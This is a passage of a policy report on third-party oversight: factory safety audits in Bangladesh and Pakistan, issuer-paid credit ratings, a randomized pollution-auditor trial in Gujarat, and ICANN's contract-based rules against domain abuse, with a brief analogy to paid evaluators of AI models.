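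Intensive advice is expensive, and factory fees and brand subscriptions have not covered the full cost. In March 2025, the US Department of Labor, which had helped fund Better Work, canceled its grants for labor programs abroad.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a widely used labor standard that covers fire safety. A local subcontractor had carried out the inspections. Workers died behind barred windows and locked exits, which are among the first things an auditor should look for.

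A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that men demanding protection money had started the fire. An auditor could not have foreseen the arson, but the standard's fire rules are meant to let people escape however a fire starts, and the certificate wrongly indicated that the factory met them. The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in further compensation. In 2019, a German court dismissed a lawsuit by survivors and relatives because they had filed it too late, without deciding whether KiK was responsible for its supplier's safety.

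Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. The owner had illegally added upper floors and installed heavy generators on them. Auditing firms had inspected at least two of the building's clothing workshops, but the auditors were not engineers, and their clients' codes covered labor conditions within the workshops. The coalition behind one of the audits later said that its inspections did not cover building structure.

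In Karachi the auditors missed or ignored hazards they were supposed to check, so better auditors might have prevented the deaths. At Rana Plaza nobody had asked the auditors to check whether the building was structurally safe, so preventing the deaths would have required changing what the audits covered.

Workers at Rana Plaza saw cracks in the walls the day before the building collapsed, but managers ordered them back inside. The workers had no union to back them if they refused. According to Boudreau, many observers directly linked the disasters of 2012 and 2013 to workers' inability to organize. Audits take place on one or two days a year, but workers are in the building every day and can report a new crack if it is safe for them to do so.

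### The Bangladesh Accord

Pressure on brands after Rana Plaza produced two rival programs. European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions in May 2013, and more than 200 companies eventually joined. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the requirement that brands submit to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target and Gap. Together the programs covered 60 to 70% of the country's clothing industry.

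The Accord differed from an ordinary code in four ways:

- Unions and brands had equal votes on its steering committee, and either side could take a dispute to arbitrators, whose decision a court could enforce.
- Engineers inspected fire, electrical and structural safety, and the Accord published their reports under each factory's name.
- Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
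- Once the Accord cut off a factory for refusing to make repairs, every member had to stop buying from it.

The inspectors found hazards in every factory they visited, and more than 80,000 in roughly the first 1,100. Most factories missed their original repair deadlines. By the time the Accord handed its inspections to a new Bangladeshi body in 2020, factories had fixed about 90 percent of the hazards from the first round, by the Accord's own count. The Accord had also barred more than a hundred factories from supplying its member brands.

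The two global unions that signed the Accord used its arbitration clause twice, both times in 2016, against brands they accused of failing to get suppliers' repairs done on time. Both brands settled, and the proceedings kept their names secret. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The small number of cases, with more than 200 companies signed up, could mean that the threat of arbitration was usually enough, or that arbitration was too slow and costly for unions to use often. The $2.3 million settlement shows that the Accord could make a brand pay for its suppliers' repairs, which no ordinary code had done.

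It is less clear that arbitration explains the repairs. The Alliance gave unions no comparable power over its members, yet it reported a repair rate of over 90% when it closed at the end of 2018. It also suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, a large number for a program that covered 600 to 700. Like the Accord, it used engineers and a shared boycott, so these may have mattered more than the arbitration clause. But the two programs coordinated their work and shared many suppliers, so repairs those factories made to satisfy the Accord also improved the Alliance's figures. The Alliance's members also knew that critics would compare them with the Accord.

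The remaining 30 to 40% of the industry, which the government inspected with the ILO's help, made repairs far more slowly. This comparison favors both private programs, although the factories left to the government were often smaller and poorer. Bossavie, Cho and Heath used labor surveys to compare garment workers with other manufacturing workers in Bangladesh, and found that conditions improved much more for the garment workers after Rana Plaza. That difference reflects the combined effect of the two programs, a higher minimum wage, and everything else that followed the collapse.

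The Accord could also miss hazards outside its mandate. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a supplier that Accord engineers had inspected, and killed 13 people. The inspections did not cover boilers at the time, which repeated on a smaller scale the gap in inspections at Rana Plaza. The Accord later added boiler inspections.

Brands and unions signed a broader International Accord in 2021 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises. They renewed it later that year for at least three more years. Membership is still voluntary, so the arbitration clause binds a brand only as long as the brand keeps renewing.

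### A randomized trial of safety committees

Bangladesh changed its labor law in July 2013 to require a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with 50 or more workers. Factory owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then hardly enforced them. The Alliance decided to enforce the law on its own suppliers. It had to phase in the program, so Boudreau could randomize which factories went first.

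The trial, published in 2024, included 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In each of 41 factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved a plan of required activities, and spent six months checking that the committee carried it out. Factories that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension. The other 43 factories had to wait for this program. Researchers visited every factory at the start, after about five months, and after nine or ten months.

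At the second visit, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the factories that had started the program. Their committees met and assessed risks more often. An index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher, mainly because of better results on a checklist that an independent assessor completed on the factory floor. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations on a single normally distributed measure would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

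Official injury counts can mislead. In the 62 factories with usable clinic logs, the share of workers who sought care fell by 15 to 16%. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly because factories reported more minor ones. An evaluator who saw only the official count might have concluded that the committees made work more dangerous.

Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs, and could rule out all but a small fall in productivity. Workers' job satisfaction dipped at first but had recovered by the last visit. The higher compliance lasted to the end of the study, when the Alliance was no longer monitoring closely. The safety index was still higher in the treated factories, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

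Nearly all the improvement came from factories that were already well managed. The poorly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied. If this holds more widely, the threat of lost orders works best on suppliers that have the skill to respond, while the worst factories need help or a different owner. The pattern also fits the findings at Nike, where monitoring worked better when combined with practical help.

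Random assignment rules out the selection effects that weaken most of the evidence on codes, but the trial's conditions limit how widely its result applies. A factory could enter only after its workers had properly elected representatives, which often took months to arrange, so the most resistant factories may never have qualified. All 84 factories were already under the Alliance's building safety program, so the trial measured only the added effect of enforcing the committee law. No worker died in an accident at any of them during the study, so the trial can't show whether committees prevent deaths. And the buyers were enforcing a public law, backed by the threat of suspension by 29 companies at once, so a single brand enforcing its own code would have had less effect.

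### Why safety improved more than union rights

LeBaron and Lister found consistent evidence that private programs fail to protect workers' right to form and join unions, known as freedom of association, though they found no such uniform failure across private programs as a whole. Programs fail to protect this right partly because an auditor can see a locked door but usually can't see that a manager fired someone for organizing. The manager can say the worker was often late, and colleagues who fear for their own jobs may not contradict him. In China and Vietnam, two of the largest clothing exporters, the law has not allowed fully independent unions, so a factory there could not honor that part of a code even if its managers wanted to.

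Short and colleagues left violations of union rights out of their counts because auditors applied those rules only to certain factories or interpreted them differently from country to country. A brand that ranks its suppliers by total violations will therefore learn very little about how they treat unions, because the totals mostly reflect items such as exits and first-aid kits.

Factory owners also have more reason to resist a union than a safety improvement. A fire door is a single expense that leaves managers in charge, while a union can ask for higher wages every year and strike to get them. Bangladeshi owners opposed the safety committees because they saw them as a step toward collective bargaining, and American retailers rejected the Accord partly because unions had a say in it. Brands that want low prices have little reason to insist on the right to unionize, since it would raise prices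 more than any other part of their codes.

Boudreau's trial suggests that safety can improve without such a shift in power. She found evidence that the committees worked by passing information from workers to managers, but little evidence that they increased workers' bargaining power. Management also appoints each committee's president. These limits on worker power may explain why owners tolerated the committees once buyers insisted on them, and they give little reason to expect the committees to become unions.

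Bangladesh's law has since gone further than most brands' audits did. In late 2025 the country ratified the ILO convention that provides for safety committees, and the interim government changed the labor law so that workers in large factories need fewer signatures to register a union. The 2013 law on safety committees had little effect until buyers threatened to stop ordering, and they have not made a similar threat over union registration.

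## Credit rating agencies and assessors paid by those they assess

Credit ratings allow a fuller test of the client-pays model than factory audits do. The two largest rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging borrowers on known dates, they often rated the same bond, and every borrower eventually repays or defaults.

### From a private opinion to a legal threshold

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and how much lenders would recover if it didn't. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale from AAA, the safest, to D, for debt in default. Moody's uses slightly different letters. Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade, and traders call the rest junk.

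John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909. Investors paid for his manual and could stop buying it if his opinions proved poor. Governments later gave such opinions legal weight. American bank regulators restricted banks' purchases of low-rated bonds in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings into its capital rule for brokers. Brokers must hold capital in case their bonds lose value, and the rule let them hold less against bonds rated investment grade by "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The rule did not define that phrase, so SEC staff decided case by case which agencies qualified, and for decades approved very few. Rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds came to rely on ratings too.

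Suppose a regulator requires insurers to hold $1 of capital for every $100 of BBB− bonds but $4 for every $100 of BB+ bonds (the numbers are invented). If a company's bonds move up one notch from BB+ to BBB−, every insurer can hold them with less capital, even if no insurer believes the rating. An agency with poor judgment can therefore still sell access to the lower capital requirement, which the legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license".

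Such rules also work only if letter ratings keep their meaning. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that skilled investors might recognize and allow for a general rise in ratings, whereas regulations and contracts adjust slowly. If agencies now give BBB− to companies that would once have received BB+, insurers can take on more risk without breaking any rule.

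### When S&P began to charge issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The economist Lawrence White, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, noticed that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying for them. By 2008 S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond could be as much as $212,500.

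The four-year gap between the two switches created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. The increase cut the average issuer's interest rate by about 0.10 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

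Jiang and colleagues found that S&P became more generous only with bonds that probably brought in larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that began charging issuers came to predict default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that charged investors. A company that pays for a rating may show the agency confidential forecasts, so some of the increase in ratings could reflect good news that investors hadn't heard. Both findings may be right if agencies paid by issuers get better information on many bonds and are lenient on some. The increase was concentrated among high-fee bonds, which suggests leniency, although large issuers may also have had more private information to share.

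Charging investors would not remove the conflict entirely, because an investor who already owns a bond doesn't want a downgrade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean toward the positions of their paying clients, and that this bias shrinks when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinize the result.

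### What happened when Fitch grew

Competition between rating agencies might make ratings worse when issuers pay for them, because issuers want high grades and can switch agencies to get them. Many policymakers thought competition would improve ratings.

Fitch was a minor agency until it expanded through mergers in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where Fitch's share grew more.

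A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure was one in nine and less certain. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded as Fitch's share grew. In one test, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

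Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting data predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch's share was high, which suggests that Fitch hadn't simply grown where defaults were hard to predict. Companies shopping for the best grade can't easily explain the result either, since S&P and Moody's rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn suspect that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its reason to protect that reputation.

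The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence from the 1974 switch that payment affects ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence from Fitch's growth that competition makes them worse.

### Adjustments to the model

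Shopping for ratings is easier with a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A bank pools loans or mortgage-backed securities and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs losses first. If the AAA tranche makes up 70% of a $500 million deal, the pool has to lose more than $150 million before its holders lose anything. The bank wants the AAA tranche as large as possible because investors accept a lower interest rate on it, but a larger AAA tranche leaves less beneath it to absorb losses.

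*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the bank arranging a CDO could bargain over the rating. The bank had free access to the agencies' rating software, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. It could discuss the assumptions with the agency's analysts and, if they couldn't agree, pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Because the bank controls the information, an agency can't easily rate a CDO without being asked, as it can a public company's bond.

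Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 collateralized debt obligations issued from 1997 to 2007 and compared its model's output with the ratings it gave. In 84% of the deals, the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than the model allowed, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points of the deal. In the group of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, it allowed an average of 42.6% of the deal, but the agency approved 69.4%, which left a smaller cushion to absorb losses. The agency also applied a looser definition of AAA than the one it reported. More than nine in ten of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only its default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that those tranches would have earned BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its reported standard.

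Mass downgrades began in 2007. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA-rated securities. Some 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches in or around November 2007, far enough to take a AAA security into junk. Tranches that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks had picked the most lenient agency, though this doesn't prove that they did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

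### The agencies' defense

The agencies had long argued that reputation kept them honest, since a rating that investors distrust is worth nothing to an issuer. Covitz and Harrison, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. But a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was right. And investors whose regulators required ratings couldn't easily stop using them. S&P and Moody's were still the two largest agencies after the crisis, which suggests that they lost little business despite an enormous failure.

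They also blamed house prices. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake about house prices and then had to downgrade many securities at once. But the mistake can't explain why an agency gave better ratings than its own model supported, or why Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments were downgraded more severely.

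Errors in the model don't explain this either, because its output was more accurate than the final ratings. Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons and found that they did not account for the adjustments. Their data cover only one agency and can't show what the analysts were thinking.

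Sharma also testified that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. In its 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, S&P acknowledged that concern for its business with issuers had influenced when it tested and introduced updates to its CDO model.

A later defense of issuer-pays, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), observes that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, and concludes that issuer-pays gives a less biased signal than the alternatives. Correct ranking helps an investor choose between two bonds, but it does not protect a pension fund that is allowed to buy anything rated AAA, because the fund relies on AAA to mean a particular level of risk.

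### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The studies of credit ratings rely on changes that researchers didn't control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the assessor, then checked the assessor's work.

Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hired and paid. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking and testing the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a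 flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the pool paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Particulates, a form of air pollution, show how the old system had worked. The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, so they could compare what auditors reported with what the engineers measured at the same plants:

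| Share of particulate readings | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit, old system | 7% | 59% |
| Just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

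The plants responded by polluting less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to that gap. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

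That threat was real, since the regulator had cut off utilities at roughly one in ten of the plants in the year before the trial. In a private regime without comparable penalties, the same reform might make reports more honest without changing conduct.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The reforms probably depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor whose work nobody rechecks, and an auditor who needs to win the next contract still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

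Factory auditors, forest certifiers and any evaluator that an AI developer pays to test its models work under some version of Gujarat's old arrangement, in which the firms being assessed paid their assessors. The full remedy is harder to apply to credit ratings, because nobody can check the risk of a ten-year bond by remeasuring it ten days later, as engineers can with a chimney's emissions. A central body could still assign agencies to issuers, which would immediately stop issuers from shopping for ratings, and judge each agency's accuracy over many bonds and years.

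### Remedies after the crisis

In 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate new structured securities such as CDOs. The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the financial crisis, required the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report to Congress, dated December 2012, but no assignment system followed.

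Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to replace ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. The SEC dropped ratings from its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013. State insurance regulators, whom the order did not cover, still use ratings to set capital requirements, and so do European bank rules. When the Federal Reserve prepared to buy corporate bonds in 2020, it decided which companies qualified mainly by whether the rating agencies had rated them investment grade.

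An attempt to make the agencies liable for their opinions failed within days. Dodd-Frank exposed them to lawsuits if issuers included ratings in the offering documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include them, but SEC rules required ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, so sales of those securities stalled. The SEC then waived the requirement.

Registration and inspection have lasted longer. Congress created a registration system in 2006, and Dodd-Frank added yearly SEC examinations. Carrier Management (2013) reported that examiners that year found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate their analysts from their sales staff. The SEC didn't name the agencies, so investors could not tell whose ratings to discount. The EU has required registration since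 2009, and its markets authority, ESMA, took over supervision in 2011. EU rules also require two ratings for structured securities and make issuers rotate agencies for some of the most complex deals.

Supervision may reduce rating inflation. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found signs that regulatory pressure made agencies less prone to inflate ratings to win market share.

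The largest penalties came through the courts. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings before the crisis. Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million in January 2017. Neither admitted breaking the law. A smaller case was more worrying in one respect because it concerned conduct after the crisis. In January 2015 S&P paid $77 million to settle claims by the SEC and two states about its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and accepted a one-year ban on rating one type of them. Most of the claims concerned ratings from 2011.

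Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the market remains concentrated. Egan-Jones (2026), a small competitor, reports, citing SEC figures, that S&P issued 50% of all outstanding ratings from registered agencies and Moody's 31.7%. Egan-Jones announced in August that the SEC had declined to register it to rate asset-backed and government securities. Registration can keep out unreliable agencies, but it also protects established ones from competition.

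Some of the old problem has moved to private loans, whose ratings the public never sees. American insurers held about $350 billion of investments with confidential ratings at the end of 2023. Staff at the state insurance regulators' association compared smaller agencies' grades with their own assessments of the same investments and found that the agencies' grades were notably higher on average. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research statistically unsound. Insurers benefit directly from higher grades, which let them hold less capital.

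## ICANN and rules enforced by contract

A company that sells internet names ending in .com needs a contract with ICANN, and ICANN writes rules into that contract. The seller has no alternative to ICANN, whereas a company that dislikes its credit rating can try another agency. ICANN's rules apply to thousands of sellers around the world, although no legislature passed them.

### From a name to a number

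Computers find one another by numerical address. When someone types example.org into a browser, a server called a resolver looks up the site's address in steps. It first queries a root server to find the directory for .org. The .org directory points it to the server that holds the records for example.org, and that server supplies the address.

All the root servers hold copies of the same file, which lists more than 1,400 top-level domains, such as .org and .de, and the directory servers for each. If two organizations published competing files and each gave .shop to a different company, the same web address could lead to different sites, depending on which file a customer's computer relied on. Anyone who publishes an address therefore wants to use the file that everyone else uses. Companies have tried to sell names in alternative roots, but most people's computers could not find those names.

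Until 1998, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, maintained the list under US government contracts, while a private company, Network Solutions, had a monopoly on registering .com names. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the government paid for much of the early internet and then deliberately passed control to private organizations. The Commerce Department applied the same policy to domain names in June 1998, when it called for a private nonprofit to take over. ICANN incorporated in California that September, but the department kept the right to approve every change to the root file.

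### The chain of contracts

ICANN signs a contract with each registry, the organization that runs the directory for a top-level domain, as Verisign does for .com. ICANN also signs a contract with each registrar it accredits. Registrars are retailers, such as GoDaddy, that sell domain names to the public, and they must include certain ICANN rules in their contracts with customers. Someone who registers a .com name in Nairobi therefore accepts ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes without ever dealing with ICANN.

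A registrar that loses its contract can no longer sell names in any of these domains. In 2007 ICANN ended its contract with RegisterFly, which had failed to renew names its customers had paid for, and about 850,000 names moved to GoDaddy. The next year ICANN ended its contract with EstDomains, an Estonian-run registrar with about 281,000 names. Security researchers had accused EstDomains of serving malware gangs, but ICANN's legal ground was that the company's president had been convicted of credit card fraud.

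ICANN's threat to terminate a registrar's contract is more credible than a bank's threat to call in the loan on a half-built dam. Customers keep their domain names when ICANN moves them to another registrar, and ICANN loses little by replacing one registrar with another.

The contracts cover only generic domains such as .com, .org and .shop. Country-code domains such as .de and .uk are national resources. Their operators have no contract with ICANN on handling abuse, according to *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of how criminals choose where to register domains.

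### Trademark disputes

ICANN's dispute procedure dates from 1999. A trademark owner files a complaint with an approved provider, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. The owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the provider's panel agrees, the registrar must cancel or transfer the name unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

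Trademark owners win more than nine in ten of the cases that WIPO panels decide. Owners tend to file when they have a strong case, and many domain holders never reply, so a high success rate does not prove bias. But the owner chooses which provider handles the case, which gives providers a reason to please owners. In 2001 the law professor Michael Geist found that owners had won 83% of cases before a single panelist and 60% before three. Providers choose the single panelists, which may explain the gap, but the holders who paid for a larger panel may also have had better defenses.

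The procedure reliably transfers names between holders, but it is less clear whether it deters people from registering infringing names. WIPO's caseload has more than tripled since 2000, to over 6,000 a year, but the number of registered names has grown roughly tenfold. Nobody knows how many infringing names people would have registered without the procedure.

### The 2024 rules on phishing and malware

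Criminals use domain names to host fake bank pages and control infected computers. For years, ICANN's contracts did little about this. Under the 2013 version, registrars only had to acknowledge reports of abuse, according to *State of the DNS in 2025* (2025), the record of a Brussels workshop held by eco, the German internet industry association.

Since 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Abuse here means phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. The contract clause, reprinted by Domain Incite, lets the registrar consider how severe the harm is and what damage a suspension might do to others. Registries have a similar duty.

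In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and sent two formal breach notices, one to the registry for .top. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which led to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names, according to an ICANN update reported in the registrar NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

These counts describe ICANN's activity, and the number of complaints is no better as a measure of abuse. ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints against registrars in the year to June 2026, 97% of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). Most of the invalid complaints could have concerned real phishing, because ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contracts, not whether the domain name was abusive.

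Two groups, the NetBeacon Institute and the DNS Research Federation, have tried to measure what registrars and registries do when someone reports a domain name. NetBeacon gets its funding from the .org registry, so it isn't independent of the industry. The Federation uses a stricter test than NetBeacon does.

| Measurement | What counts as success | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeacon | Action within 30 days, apparently including action by web hosts | Mid-80% range, before ICANN's breach notices | Above 90%, late 2024 |
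| DNS Research Federation | Registrar or registry disables the name within 24 hours | 13%, September 2024 | 20%, early 2025 |
| DNS Research Federation | The same, within 7 days | 20%, September 2024 | 55%, spring 2025 |

SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the registry for the Dutch .nl domain, states that the share of abuse reports acted on within 30 days rose from 84% to 94%. On those figures, the share that led to no action fell by more than half. But an attack often does its damage within a day, so many of the suspensions counted in the 30-day rate probably came too late for the victims. The 24-hour rate is a better indicator of harm, and it remained low.

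Both sets of figures show improvement, but several things besides the contracts could explain it. An EU cybersecurity directive that covers domain registration began to apply in October 2024. Companies were selling faster detection tools, and NetBeacon was offering a free service that sends abuse reports to the right company. The DNS Research Federation has no data from before April 2024. Its paper *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) says it is too early to credit the new rules.

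The new duties don't apply to country-code domains, so an evaluator could use them as a comparison group and check whether responses improved more in generic domains after April 2024. The comparison would be difficult because country-code registries don't mark suspended names in a standard way. Criminals who found .top harder to use might also move to a country code, which would increase abuse in the comparison group and make the contracts look more effective than they were.

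### Whether there is less abuse

Faster suspensions could leave the amount of abuse unchanged if criminals buy more names. Rose and Aaron (2026), of the consultancy Interisle, counted how many new generic names were on the blocklists that email providers and browsers use to keep out dangerous sites. Of the 85 million names registered in 2025, 8.5 million were on a blocklist by May 2026. Rose and Aaron estimate that criminals bought about twice that many, or 20% of the total. This estimate assumes that another 2% of the year's names will be added to blocklists by December, and that criminals buy two undetected names for every three that blocklists catch.

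Over two years, ICANN's investigations dealt with a number of names equal to about 0.3% of the blocklisted names from 2025 alone. This comparison understates ICANN's influence, because registrars may suspend many names on their own to avoid an investigation. Still, the case of .top suggests that the effect may be limited. After the breach notice of July 2024, the .top registry became one of the most improved at disabling reported names within a day. Yet in 2025 it took in 5.2 million new names, 35% of which ended up on a blocklist, compared with 5% for .com. The registry had apparently changed how it handled complaints but remained attractive to criminals.

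The industry disputes what blocklists measure. Christian Dawson, who runs a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argues in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* that blocklists include scams and spam outside ICANN's definition of abuse. He adds that an email provider can block a name on moderate suspicion because it can easily reverse a mistake, while suspending a name takes down every website and mailbox attached to it. These differences are a good reason not to treat 10% as the share of names that registrars should have suspended, but they don't explain why abuse is so concentrated. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names, and Rose and Aaron found a registrar with 88% of its new registrations on a blocklist.

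Price probably explains part of that concentration. *INFERMAL* associated each dollar off the price of a name with 49% more malicious registrations, and automated registration tools with 401% more. These are correlations, and registrars that sell cheaply may also be lax in other ways. The seller collects the registration fee, while the victims of abuse bear the loss. Rose told government representatives at ICANN that tolerating abuse can make commercial sense for a seller, in a speech reproduced in Piscitello (2026), *Interisle Study Presented to ICANN Government Advisory Committee*.

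The 2024 rules probably made registrars and registries respond more often, especially where ICANN threatened a company's contract. There is no good evidence yet that they reduced the number of domain names criminals buy.

### American oversight and the 2016 transition

ICANN could abuse its power, and for its first eighteen years the main check on it was the US government. The Commerce Department could award the contract for work on the root to someone else, and in 2012 it came close to doing so. ICANN's chairman had left in 2011 to join a company that sold new top-level domains, weeks after the board approved a program to create them. In March 2012 the department announced that no bidder for the next contract, including ICANN, had met its requirements, which now included a policy on conflicts of interest. ICANN improved its bid and won the contract that July.

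Other governments resented this arrangement, more so after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role if ICANN's participants designed a replacement that didn't put governments in charge. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

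New bylaws replaced the government's oversight. Groups representing the domain industry, other businesses, users and governments can now jointly reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. People harmed when ICANN breaks its bylaws can also seek independent review by outside arbitrators, whose rulings are now binding. Under an earlier version of this procedure, rulings were only advisory, although ICANN gave way after losing the first case in 2010 and approved the .xxx domain for pornography.

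### The blocked sale of .org

The new arrangement faced its hardest test over .org, which many charities use. In November 2019 the Internet Society, the nonprofit that owns the .org registry, agreed to sell it to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. Months earlier ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices, over the objections of nearly everyone who commented. A former ICANN chief executive was advising Ethos. Charities feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in to governments that wanted critics offline. Ethos offered to limit price increases and to set up an advisory council.

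The registry contract required ICANN's consent to the sale. ICANN asked for more information and extended its deadline several times. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse and warned that his office would act if necessary to protect the nonprofit community. The board refused on 30 April, citing the change from a nonprofit to a for-profit owner and the $360 million of debt the deal would place on the registry.

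The timing suggests that Becerra's letter mattered, although charities and members of Congress had opposed the sale for months and the board had its own reasons. Becerra was the only prominent opponent with legal authority over ICANN. That authority came from ICANN's incorporation in California, so it continued after federal oversight ended.

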